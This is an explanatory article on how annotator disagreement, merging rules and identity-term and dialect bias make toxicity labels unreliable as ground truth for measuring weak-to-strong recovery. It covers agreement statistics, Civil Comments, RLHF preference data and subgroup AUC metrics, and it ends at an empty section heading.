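# Annotator disagreement and unreliable ground truth in toxicity datasets used to measure weak-to-strong recovery

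## How recovery from weak supervision is measured, and where toxicity labels come from

Weak-to-strong generalization is a research method in AI alignment in which a smaller, less capable language model supplies the training labels for a larger one. It stands in for an experiment nobody can yet run directly, in which people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. If the large model learns from the small model's flawed labels and still outperforms it, that is some evidence that flawed human supervision could also get good behaviour from a system more capable than its supervisors. Researchers usually measure success by the share of the performance gap between the two models that the larger one closes.

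Safety classification seems a natural place to test weak-to-strong training, because people want future systems to judge correctly whether a comment is abusive or a chatbot's reply is harmful. But people disagree about toxicity far more than about school science questions, and every number in a weak-to-strong experiment depends on human labels. Recovery may be low on toxicity data because the student model learned little, or because the labels are too unreliable to show what it learned.

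### Three models and one fraction

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out the procedure. Working at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family, they did the following for each language task:

1. They split the labelled data in half, keeping related items (those that share a question, for instance) on the same side. A small model trained on the first half with the dataset's own reference labels. This is the **weak supervisor**.
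2. The weak supervisor then labelled the second half. Its labels were "soft", meaning probabilities such as 0.83 and not a bare yes or no. A large model trained on them, and this is the **strong student**. No reference label enters its training.
3. A fresh copy of the large model trained on reference labels directly. This is the **strong ceiling**, which Burns and colleagues gloss as "everything the strong model knows".

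All three models then take the same test, and the *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 0.70, the student 0.76 and the ceiling 0.80. The student has recovered 0.06 of the 0.10 gap between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 1 means that the student did as well with the weak supervisor's labels as it would have done with the reference labels. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, gets 0. To score above 0, the student must make some errors in predicting the supervisor's answers, which is the task it was trained on.

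PGR is a ratio of two differences, so it is unstable when those differences are small. If the ceiling in the example scored 0.78, PGR would be 0.75 with the same student and the same supervisor. When the differences are close to zero, the ratio becomes meaningless. EleutherAI, an open research group, repeated the experiment with a half-billion-parameter supervisor and an eight-billion-parameter student. It set aside four datasets because all three models scored above 0.999 on them, which left no gap to recover.

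This procedure uses the reference labels to train the weak supervisor, train the ceiling model, and score all three models. EleutherAI divides its data into four portions: one with reference labels for training the supervisor, one with the supervisor's predictions for training the student, one with more of those predictions for deciding when to stop the student's training, and a test portion with reference labels. Only the student is trained without direct use of the reference labels, and they still affect it through the supervisor's predictions.

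Burns and colleagues call these labels "ground truth" and note that none will exist for the real problem, because nobody will know the answers to tasks that only a superhuman model can do. They use the labels anyway "for scientific and evaluation purposes". They recovered roughly half the gap on ordinary language tasks and about a tenth on data recording which chatbot replies people preferred. Treating labels as ground truth is reasonable when a chess puzzle has a known best move, but for toxicity it helps to look at how people make the labels.

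### From a comment to a label

To label a toxicity dataset, its makers typically write instructions that define toxicity, have several people rate each text, and use a rule to merge the ratings into one label.

Civil Comments is the largest of the well-known toxicity datasets. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools, introduced it in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. The text comes from a commenting platform for news sites, which shut down in 2017 according to the website of Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service. A comment counts as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a conversation, so raters have to predict how someone else would feel. They choose among "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic".

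*Bias Discovery Within Human Raters* (Marchiori Manerba, Guidotti and colleagues, 2022) reports 15,855,266 toxicity ratings from 8,899 raters on 1,804,874 comments, an average of just under nine ratings per comment. Comments normally had three to ten raters, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, but *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) reports one comment with 4,936. Jigsaw attributes the outliers to sampling and to its methods for keeping raters accurate, which suggests that some comments were used to check raters' accuracy.

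Civil Comments merges its ratings into a fraction, so a comment that seven of ten raters call toxic gets 0.7. Other datasets take a majority vote and store only the result. Arhin and colleagues give the example of a text that four of five raters find offensive. Civil Comments would store 0.8, while HateXplain (which has three raters per post) and the Social Bias Inference Corpus would store "offensive". Most of the extra information in the fraction is lost when an experiment needs a yes-or-no label. By convention, a Civil Comments score of 0.5 or above counts as toxic, so a comment that half of its raters called toxic gets the same label as one that all of them did.

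The cut matters most for contested items. Take a comment that 40% of all potential raters would call toxic, and draw panels at random. A panel of five will produce the merged label "toxic" about 32% of the time. A panel of ten does so about 37% of the time, slightly more often, because a five-five tie counts as toxic. For such a comment the reference label is close to a lottery ticket, and doubling the panel does not fix it. (For a comment that 5% of people would call toxic, either panel gets the majority view nearly every time.)

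Even the reported share of toxic comments varies slightly between papers. Borkan and colleagues report 8.00%. Arhin and colleagues, using the 0.5 threshold on the same number of comments, count 120,084 toxic comments, or 6.7%. Different handling of comments near the threshold might explain the difference, but it amounts to about 24,000 comments.

Borkan and colleagues assume a test set with reliable labels, but they call this assumption "significant" and say that it does not hold in every use. To address this, they collected many ratings per real comment and also tested on a synthetic set of simple template sentences built to be clearly toxic or clearly harmless.

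### Scores for models, scores for raters

Weak-to-strong studies mostly report either *accuracy* or *ROC AUC*. Accuracy is the share of test items on which the model's label matches the reference label. It can be misleading when one class is rare, since a model that never flags anything is 92% accurate on data that are 8% toxic. Burns and colleagues avoid this by balancing their test sets, so that guessing yields 50%. ROC AUC, which EleutherAI uses, is calculated from the model's scores without a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. An AUC of 1.0 means that every toxic item scores higher than every non-toxic one, and random scores would give 0.5.

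Agreement between raters needs its own statistics. *Raw agreement* is how often two raters give the same label. *Cohen's kappa* corrects this for luck. It first asks how often two raters would match if each kept their own overall rate of "toxic" answers but handed them out at random, and then takes the share of the remaining room that the raters actually fill:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

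where $p_o$ is raw agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. *Krippendorff's alpha* rests on the same idea, stated in terms of disagreement (one minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement), and it copes with any number of raters and with missing ratings. Crowdsourced data need that, since no rater sees every comment. Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025), in *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, cite 0.667 as the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

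Kappa can be low when toxic comments are rare, even if raters agree on most comments. In each row below, two raters label 1,000 comments and disagree on 100 of them. Only rater A labels 50 of those comments toxic, and only rater B labels the other 50 toxic.

| Toxic rate per rater | Both say toxic | They differ | Both say not toxic | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
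| 50% | 450 | 100 | 450 | 90% | 50.0% | 0.80 |
| 8% | 30 | 100 | 870 | 90% | 85.3% | 0.32 |
| 5% | 0 | 100 | 900 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

Raw agreement stays the same, while kappa falls from a respectable value to worse than chance. Statisticians have long known about this problem. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* works through similar cases, including one with a negative kappa, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* warns that the problem affects all kappa-like measures. Some critics blame the statistic itself. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* reports the complaint that kappa is calculated as if raters were guessing, so two competent people get no credit for agreeing that most cases are ordinary.

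For toxicity data, though, I think the low number usually deserves some respect.

In the middle row, rater A calls 80 comments toxic, and rater B agrees on only 30 of them. The raters agree much more often on harmless comments, so balancing the test set lowers their overall agreement. If an experimenter used A's labels as the reference and drew equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, B would match 37.5% of the toxic labels and 94.6% of the non-toxic ones. Overall agreement would fall from 90% to 66%. ROC AUC also weights the two classes equally, since every pair it compares contains one comment from each. Merged labels from nine or ten raters are more stable than one person's, so the real drop is smaller, but agreement still falls.

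Kappas are also hard to compare across datasets because they depend on how common each label is. Arhin and colleagues count 61% of HateXplain as offensive or hateful, compared with 7% of Civil Comments. Equally careful annotators would produce quite different kappas on the two datasets.

### Slips, patterns and real disputes

None of these statistics reveals why raters differ, and for weak-to-strong experiments the reason matters more than the amount.

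Some labels are wrong by accident, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button or misses the insult in the last line of a long post. These *random label errors* can't be predicted from the text, so no model of any size can learn them. Using more raters per item will mostly average them out.

*Systematic label error* follows a pattern that a model can learn. The standard example is a harmless comment that raters mark as toxic because it mentions gay people or Muslims. Borkan and colleagues point out that models tend to learn the simplest associations that predict the labels, and an association with a single word is among the simplest. Adding raters does not correct the error if they share it, and agreement statistics do not reveal it, because raters who all make the same mistake agree with each other.

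In *genuine disagreement*, raters hold stable but different views of the same text, and no single label is correct for all of them. Arhin and colleagues contrast this with image data, where labelling a kayak as a dolphin is a mistake under any interpretation. In *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) offer a way to distinguish genuine disagreement from error, at least in principle. They treat disagreement as reducible noise if it shrinks when raters get more context, time or expertise, and as difference of opinion if it persists. They argue that some comments may have no correct label, and that the ground truth for these is the share of raters who object.

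Pachinger and colleagues tried to separate real disagreement from rater error in actual comments. They had master's students in data science re-rate 1,983 Wikipedia comments from an earlier Jigsaw dataset (not Civil Comments), most of them with five raters each. They then read 60 comments that had split three to two in favour of "toxic". They judged 46 to be open to interpretation, typically because of borderline rudeness. Seven were plain insults or incitements that two raters had not rated toxic, and four were plainly not toxic. Among these close votes, real disagreement therefore outnumbered plain error by about four to one. This ratio is a poor guide to other datasets because the team deliberately picked milder toxic comments, which makes borderline cases common. It also depends on the team's own judgement of which cases were plain, which is another rating.

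Systematic error is harder to distinguish from disagreement than these definitions suggest. Suppose most raters find a dialect phrase offensive, but the people who speak the dialect do not. The merged label contains a systematic error if it was meant to capture the speakers' judgement, but records a majority opinion if it was meant to capture the judgement of all readers. Datasets rarely specify the intended group closely enough to settle which description is right.

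### Two explanations for a low figure

Suppose an experiment recovers 60% of the gap on science questions and 20% on toxicity. One explanation is that the student learned about as much on toxicity as it did on science, but the labels used to score it and to train the ceiling are partly wrong or arbitrary. PGR compares three scores that all depend on these labels, so the 20% would partly reflect flaws in the labels.

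The other explanation is that the student really has learned less because its learning signal was weaker. In EleutherAI's interpretation of why weak-to-strong training works, the training data favour the weak supervisor's rules of thumb, since those rules produced the data, and the student does better than its supervisor only because pretraining has already inclined it towards the true concept. On toxicity that inclination may be weak, or the supervisor's rules of thumb, such as "flag anything that mentions a minority", may be unusually easy to copy. Burns and colleagues likewise suspect that much depends on how easily a student can imitate its supervisor's errors, and their own first experiments support this. A shortfall from weaker learning would remain even if the test labels were perfect.

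If the measurement is at fault, the remedy is better test labels, and the method may already work on safety data. If the signal is weak, better test labels will only show the failure more clearly.

Bad labels can both lower the recovery figure and cause the student to learn less. Bad reference labels in the first half of the data make a worse weak supervisor, which then passes a worse signal to the student. Replacing the test labels would correct only the part of the shortfall that arises in scoring. Correcting the rest would require relabeling the first half of the data, then retraining the supervisor and the student.

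## Annotation studies: how often raters disagree about toxicity and harm

In well-known toxicity datasets, chance-corrected agreement between raters ranges from 0.136 to 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667. Data for training safer chatbots look no more reliable. Low agreement can come from errors, but it can also have other causes.

### Comments and posts

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, asked crowd workers whether each of 115,737 Wikipedia discussion comments contained a personal attack or harassment. They tested several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. They also removed raters who did badly on test questions and collected at least ten judgments per comment. Krippendorff's alpha was still only 0.45. Later, 40 undergraduates highlighted any attacks in 1,089 of the comments, and their alpha for whole comments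 was 0.53, according to *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018).

Even with an alpha of 0.45, raters can predict the majority view well. Wulczyn and colleagues collected 20 judgments on each of 8,000 comments and used some of the raters to predict the majority verdict of ten others. A single rater reached an AUC of 0.885, three raters reached 0.955 and ten reached 0.985. Part of that rise occurs because one yes-or-no vote cannot rank comments finely. Ten raters do well because most comments are easy and they get those right. Predicting what share of the other ten saw an attack was much harder, and ten raters reached a rank correlation of only 0.71, where 1 would be perfect.

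Agreement on Civil Comments is far lower. In *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification*, Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) calculated an alpha of 0.136 for toxicity in the original ratings, which they date to 2017. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) collected newer ratings from separate pools of raters to compare demographic groups. The control pool had an alpha of 0.240. These raters had passed a screening test, which may have raised agreement. But the study also drew 30% of its comments from those that Perspective API scored above 0.6, and a larger share of toxic comments can raise alpha by itself.

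More experienced raters do not always agree more with each other. Dutta and colleagues gave 50 comments from the Civil Comments dataset, chosen to span different levels of disagreement, to two pools of people who worked with subjective data. Agreement was lower among the six raters with at least five years' experience (alpha of 0.269) than among the four with one year's experience (0.400).

*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) collected three judgments on each of 44,671 social media posts for the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC). Pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a post was offensive, with an alpha of 0.51. They agreed 94% of the time on whether the writer belonged to the group being talked about, but alpha was only 0.17 because they rarely answered "yes".

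*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), the most recent of these datasets, keeps each comment in its conversation. For each of six languages, three annotators read Reddit threads and judged whether a comment might come across as toxic, polarizing or negative towards a person or group. Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was lowest for Dutch (0.32) and highest for Turkish (0.60). Experts labelled the Dutch comments and the English ones (0.35), while students labelled the Turkish ones. The comments also differed between languages, so these scores do not show that students are better annotators.

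### Data for training safer chatbots

Developers usually collect safety data as comparisons. A rater sees two replies and picks the better one, or the more harmful one.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes Anthropic's widely used dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowd workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn, so each comparison records one person's choice. Anthropic's researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons and agreed with the crowd workers about 63% of the time, which they call "poor". They suspect that the sample was unusually hard. The largest model trained to predict the crowd workers' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did. One likely reason is that the model learned from many workers and so averaged out some of their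 individual errors.

OpenAI reports higher agreement for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI had chosen its about 40 contractors partly for their skill at spotting harmful output. But the labellers mostly judged which reply was better overall, and OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling training data.

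The later *Safe RLHF* (2023) had raters judge safety and helpfulness separately. It reports 66.53% agreement on which reply is safer and 69.00% on which is more helpful, compared with 61.65% when raters had to weigh both at once. Some of the disagreement in mixed data like Anthropic's may therefore come from raters trading off helpfulness against harm differently.

In *BeaverTails* (2023), a set of questions and answers labelled for harm, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. These figures come from quality control, in which inspectors checked batches of labels and rejected any batch with less than 90% agreement, so they measure how well the annotators had learned the project's rules.

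| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters per item | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | Personal attack? | 10 or more | alpha 0.45 | Wulczyn and colleagues |
| Wikipedia comments, students | Personal attack? | about 4 | alpha 0.53 | *Extractive Adversarial Networks* |
| Civil Comments, 2017 ratings | Toxic? | mostly 4 to 10 | alpha 0.136 | Dutta and colleagues |
| Civil Comments, 2022 control pool | Toxic? | – | alpha 0.240 | Dutta and colleagues |
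| Civil Comments, two expert pools | Toxic? | 6 and 4 | alpha 0.269 and 0.400 | Dutta and colleagues |
| SBIC | Offensive to anyone? | 3 | 76% raw, alpha 0.51 | Sap and colleagues |
| ToxiREX | Possibly toxic? | 3 | kappa 0.32 to 0.60 | Schouten and colleagues |
| Anthropic comparisons | More helpful, or more harmful, reply | 1, plus a researcher on a sample | about 63% raw | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
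| InstructGPT comparisons | Better reply | – | 72.6% and 77.3% raw | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
| Safe RLHF comparisons | Safer reply | – | 66.53% raw | *Safe RLHF* |
| BeaverTails | Harmful answer? | – | 88% to 92% in quality control | *BeaverTails* |

### Which figures can be compared

The BeaverTails figure is not comparable to the others because it measures how closely raters followed a rulebook. The expert pools' figures are not comparable either, because they cover only 50 comments, chosen based on how much earlier raters had disagreed about them.

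The alphas are also hard to compare, because they depend on how common toxic texts are. If Civil Comments raters had given yes-or-no answers and called 8% of comments toxic, an alpha of 0.136 would correspond to raw agreement of about 87%, well above the 76% that SBIC raters reached with an alpha of 0.51.

The figures are more consistent when the two answers are about equally common. Workers called 44.8% of posts in SBIC offensive, and the majority found 41% of comments in the English part of ToxiREX possibly toxic. The kappa of 0.35 for the English part of ToxiREX corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 69%. When raters choose between two replies, guessing would give about 50% agreement. Across these datasets, two people agree between 63% and 77% of the time. This is the more useful range for weak-to-strong experiments because Burns and colleagues also balance their test sets, but it describes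 single raters rather than merged labels.

### Why raters differ

Zhang and colleagues sort the causes into four groups: differences between raters, problems with the text itself, unclear instructions, and true randomness.

Raters differ in background, personal standards and how they were recruited. Some crowd workers claim to live in the United States to get better-paid tasks, then misread American expressions.

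A text may give raters too little context to judge it. Arhin and colleagues found the fragment "why Arabs lose wars" in HateXplain, where raters had to label it without knowing who wrote it or to whom. Sarcasm is also hard to judge. Dutta and colleagues give the example of a commenter who calls an opponent "an amusing fellow" and praises his latest "zinger", which one reader could take as harassment and another as dry but civil.

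Unclear instructions can matter more than either. In the early months of BeaverTails, researchers and annotators disagreed about what counts as a harmless response to a harmful prompt and how a chatbot should handle topics such as gun control. Clearer criteria raised agreement by about 15%. Arhin and colleagues measured the effect of instructions more directly by labelling 100 posts from each of three datasets under different rules. Under the strict rule, a post was offensive if it contained any word the rater considered offensive. Under the relaxed rule, it was offensive if the rater could imagine it being offensive at all, with or without such words. The merged labels under the two rules matched 95% of the time on Civil Comments but only 59% on SBIC. SBIC contains many cruel jokes with no rude words, and their labels depend largely on which rule is used.

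Schouten and colleagues investigated what caused the disagreements in their own data. Their annotators had described what each toxic comment implied, such as whom it was about and whether the claim was negative. The annotators then reviewed 47 English comments, this time seeing each other's answers, and sorted their disagreements by cause. Some were errors. In others, both answers were correct, such as when one annotator named President Erdoğan as the target and another named his government. The annotators called a disagreement subjective when they read the comment differently but accepted each other's reading as valid. A few disagreements fit none of these categories.

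The causes of disagreement varied by question. All three annotators agreed on whether the implied claim was positive, neutral or negative for 55% of comments. Error explained a further 21%, nearly half of the disagreement. They agreed on what kind of claim it was (about someone's situation, qualities or behaviour, for example), a harder question, for only 38% of comments. Error explained another 11%, less than a fifth of the disagreement, while compatible answers explained 23% and different readings 15%.

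This supports the view that much disagreement about toxicity is legitimate, but only indirectly. All three annotators had already judged the 47 comments toxic, so the exercise does not cover disagreement about the toxic label itself, which weak-to-strong experiments use. People who can see a colleague's answer may also be generous about calling it valid. Pachinger and colleagues did look at toxicity labels, and they judged most close votes open to interpretation.

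### When the same rater labels a text twice

Asking the same rater again is the clearest way to separate mistakes from opinions, because raters will repeat a stable view but probably won't repeat an accidental click.

Few studies check how often raters repeat their own labels. Arhin and colleagues did so on a small scale with the 100 SBIC posts, leaving at least a week between rounds. Three of the five researchers used the multiple-rule scheme. On average, they repeated their own label 86% of the time under the strict rule, 89% under the relaxed rule, and 89% under a third rule based on whether a post would still be offensive if a member of the group it mentions had written it. The other two gave each post a single label and averaged 91%.

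In the same study, three annotators, presumably the same three people, all agreed on 64% of these posts under the strict and relaxed rules and on 67% under the third. When three people split two to one, one of the three possible pairs still agrees, so two annotators agreed on average about 76% of the time under the first two rules and 78% under the third.

Two raters disagreed with each other on 22% to 24% of posts, while a single rater changed their own mind on 11% to 14%, a gap of 10 to 13 percentage points. If slips were the only source of disagreement, the two rates would be about the same. By this rough measure, raters' own inconsistency could account for about half of the disagreement between them, and the rest comes from stable differences in view.

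That estimate comes from three people and 100 posts, and it could be wrong in either direction. The researchers may have remembered some of their first answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are. Paid crowd workers hurrying through hundreds of comments probably slip more often than people studying annotation. But a changed answer is not always a slip, since a rater who is undecided about a borderline joke may answer differently on different days. Zhang and colleagues add that people's beliefs about what is acceptable can shift over time, though a week is rather short for that.

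In Dutta and colleagues' expert ratings of 50 comments, the two pools reached alphas of 0.269 and 0.400 for toxicity, but 0.586 and 0.813 for profanity. Careless raters would have had low agreement on both, so the disagreement about toxicity does not seem to come from inattention.

Test questions screen out only the most careless raters. Wulczyn and colleagues let raters continue if they got three in ten test questions wrong, and the initial test excluded only about 2% of them.

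### What merging hides

Most of this disagreement is removed before the data reaches a model. Researchers routinely turn the fractions in Civil Comments into yes-or-no majority labels. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), for instance, does this for 448,000 comments. The resulting labels depend heavily on how many people rated each comment.

Despite the average of nearly nine ratings, almost two-thirds of Civil Comments have exactly four. Arhin and colleagues give the counts, grouped here into wider bands:

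| Raters per comment | Comments | Labelled toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1,185,465 | 3,028 | 0.3% |
| 5–10 | 542,226 | 61,955 | 11.4% |
| 11–50 | 7,207 | 2,785 | 38.6% |
| 51–100 | 68,645 | 51,545 | 75.1% |
| More than 100 | 1,331 | 771 | 57.9% |

The number of raters per comment clearly was not random. Comments that seemed likely to be toxic were apparently sent to more raters or used as test questions. Either way, label quality differs between the two classes. About 44% of the toxic labels each come from more than 50 people, while 70% of the non-toxic labels each come from three or four.

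With only four raters, a comment's label can depend heavily on the rule that ties count as toxic. If 40% of potential raters would call a comment toxic, four randomly chosen raters have about a 52% chance of labeling it toxic, compared with 32% for five. If the rule required a true majority, the chance with four raters would be only 18%. With 60 raters, the chance of a toxic label falls below 8%, and the tie rule hardly matters. Since so few four-rater comments are labeled toxic, most of them are probably easy cases. But a comment that a fifth of readers would object to still has a 41% chance of drawing no objections from four raters.

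Arhin and colleagues note that one objection from three raters gives a score of 0.33, while 100 objections from 1,000 raters give 0.10, so the first comment looks more toxic. But the first score is very weak evidence, because one vote in three is compatible with anywhere from about 1% to 90% of all raters objecting. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, cite a recommendation of at least 12 to 15 raters per item, which fewer than 5% of the comments in Civil Comments meet.

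Datasets also differ in how they score raters' uncertainty. If a Civil Comments score is the share of all raters who chose a toxic option, as Arhin and colleagues describe it, every "Hard to Say" pushes a comment towards "not toxic". For SBIC, whose raters can answer "maybe", Arhin and colleagues count a score of 0.5 as offensive. The same uncertainty can therefore help produce opposite labels in the two datasets.

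Other steps remove contested items or ratings. Anthropic left out comparisons in which the crowd worker expressed only the weakest preference, so the published data contain fewer close calls than the raters faced. Wulczyn and colleagues deleted ratings in which one worker had marked a comment as both an attack and not an attack. This was sensible, but it also removed one of the few visible signs of rater mistakes.

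A few annotators can also shape a large share of the labels. One annotator helped label 28% of HateXplain, where each post has only three raters. At Anthropic, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the comparisons at the stage when the company selected its regular workers. If one of them has an unusual view of swearing, for example, that view affects thousands of labels, and a model can learn it like any other systematic error.

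Merging raters' votes into a majority label discards useful information. Wulczyn and colleagues trained the same classifiers both on majority labels and, separately, on the share of raters who called a comment an attack. Training on the shares gave better results for every type of classifier they tried, even at predicting the majority label, and raised their best model's AUC from 0.959 to 0.966.

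### When models write the labels

Developers increasingly use models for some of the labelling. Schouten and colleagues used GPT-4o to label about 125,000 training comments and human annotators to label a test set of just under 3,000. *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (2024) uses data in which every chatbot response has three labels from humans and three from language models (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2).

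Adding model labels is a poor substitute for adding human raters, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Schouten and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models are biased towards labelling text as toxic.

Arhin and colleagues' small re-labelling exercise shows what such an error might look like. They ran Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier much simpler than today's language models, on their 100 SBIC posts. It matched the dataset's original labels 56% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, but matched the researchers' strict labels 83% of the time. The strict labels depended entirely on whether a post contained an offensive word.

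## Annotation studies: how identity terms and raters' backgrounds change the labels

Detoxify's labels for the SBIC posts followed offensive words. The problem is more serious when labels follow words that are not offensive. Jigsaw's first classifiers for Wikipedia comments gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Such patterns can come from the text, because some words and dialects occur more often in comments that raters call toxic. They can also come from the raters, if the raters share a view that other readers reject.

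### Identity terms

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the high scores to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the training data had the same rate, roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with about 38% for "homosexual" and 11% for "black". With so few harmless uses of "gay" in the training data, a model can correctly label most of the comments containing the word by treating the word itself as toxic.

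None of this requires a rater to make a mistake. Every label could be right and the model would still learn the shortcut.

Dixon and colleagues kept the existing labels and added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless, to balance the identity terms that appeared too often in toxic comments. For testing, they inserted identity terms into simple templates to produce 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. The added passages raised the average AUC on these sentences from 0.952 to 0.960, while adding 4,620 random passages lowered it to 0.946. This supports their explanation but does not prove that the raters were accurate, because extra harmless examples would also dilute any wrong labels.

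On ordinary Wikipedia comments, the remedy lowered the AUC only from 0.960 to 0.959. In a weak-to-strong experiment, a single score for the whole test set could therefore hide this kind of bias almost entirely.

Civil Comments has a similar imbalance. Borkan and colleagues had crowd workers mark the identities referred to in 450,000 of the comments, which caught phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a word list might miss. Raters had judged 8% of all comments toxic. The share was 28% for comments that mentioned homosexuality, 23% for heterosexuality and 21% for transgender people, compared with 15% for men and 14% for women. These figures cannot show how much of the difference comes from real abuse and how much from raters being too quick to object.

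### Measuring bias against one group

Because an overall score can hide identity-term bias, Borkan and colleagues split the test set in two. The *subgroup* contains the comments that mention a particular identity, and the *background* contains the rest. They then calculate three AUCs:

- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and non-toxic comments within the subgroup. A low value means that the model cannot tell them apart.
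- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with non-toxic subgroup comments. A low value means that the model tends to score harmless mentions of the group above real abuse elsewhere.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares non-toxic background comments with toxic subgroup comments. A low value means that the model tends to miss abuse that mentions the group.

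Suppose a model gives eight comments these scores:

| | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the group | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.50, 0.70 |
| Do not mention it | 0.60, 0.80 | 0.10, 0.20 |

Within the subgroup, both toxic comments score higher than both harmless ones, so subgroup AUC is 1.0, and BNSP AUC is also 1.0. But the harmless subgroup comment at 0.70 scores higher than the toxic background comment at 0.60, so one of the four BPSN pairs is misordered and BPSN AUC is 0.75. Overall AUC is still 0.94 because only one of the 16 pairs is misordered.

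An early version of Perspective API's classifier showed the same pattern on the template sentences. For "homosexual", subgroup AUC was 0.98 but BPSN AUC was 0.43, worse than random scoring. For "gay", BPSN AUC was 0.57. In a later version, built with Dixon and colleagues' remedy, the BPSN AUCs for the two terms rose to 0.91 and 0.84.

AUC changes only when comments end up in the wrong order, so a model can give a group higher scores without affecting it. Borkan and colleagues capture this with the *average equality gap*. For non-toxic comments it is

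$$\text{gap} = \tfrac{1}{2} - P(\text{background score} > \text{subgroup score})$$

and it ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, with 0 meaning that neither group tends to score higher. In the early classifier, "black" had a BPSN AUC of 0.99 but a gap of 0.26, so harmless sentences with that word outscored harmless background sentences about 76% of the time. In the later version the gap was 0.32. Shifts like this could matter in weak-to-strong training even when they cause no errors in ranking, because Burns and colleagues' students learn from the supervisor's probabilities.

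On real comments, Borkan and colleagues found lower AUCs and more variation between groups than on the templates. Both versions of the classifier tended to score harmless comments about identity too high, especially comments about Black, gay and Jewish people. The templates avoid a problem with the real comments, which were labeled by crowd workers. If those workers also flag harmless mentions of identity, a model that does the same will look less biased than it is.

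### Dialect

The evidence on dialect concerns the labels more directly. African American English (AAE) is a dialect common among African Americans, though many do not use it in every context. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers. They used an existing language model to estimate from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in AAE. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in one collection of 24,783 tweets, and with the label "abusive" at 0.35 in another of 99,996.

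A correlation alone does not show that raters misjudged the dialect. The tweets in the smaller collection came from a search that started with terms in a hate speech database, and 77% of them were labeled "offensive". The correlation may partly reflect which AAE tweets that search picked up.

Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment. They gave 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of crowd workers and collected five judgments per tweet from each group. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect, with instructions to treat dialect as a clue to the writer's race. The third received a prompt to consider the writer's likely race directly. These were their answers for AAE tweets when asked whether the tweet could offend anyone:

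| What workers saw | No | Maybe | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 32.3% | 25.1% | 42.5% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 44.1% | 22.7% | 33.1% |
| Tweet and likely race of writer | 41.4% | 28.4% | 30.1% |

The share of "yes" answers fell by 9 to 12 percentage points, although the tweets were the same. Workers also said whether each tweet offended them personally. On that question, only the prompt about race had a statistically significant effect, lowering "yes" answers from 26.9% to 18.0%.

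This is good evidence that raters' labels depend on what they assume about the writer, but weaker evidence that the lower figures are correct. About 75% of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) warn in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* that information about the writer can also have the opposite effect by triggering raters' prejudices. A stronger test would compare all three sets of answers with the judgments of people who speak the dialect.

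### Who the raters are

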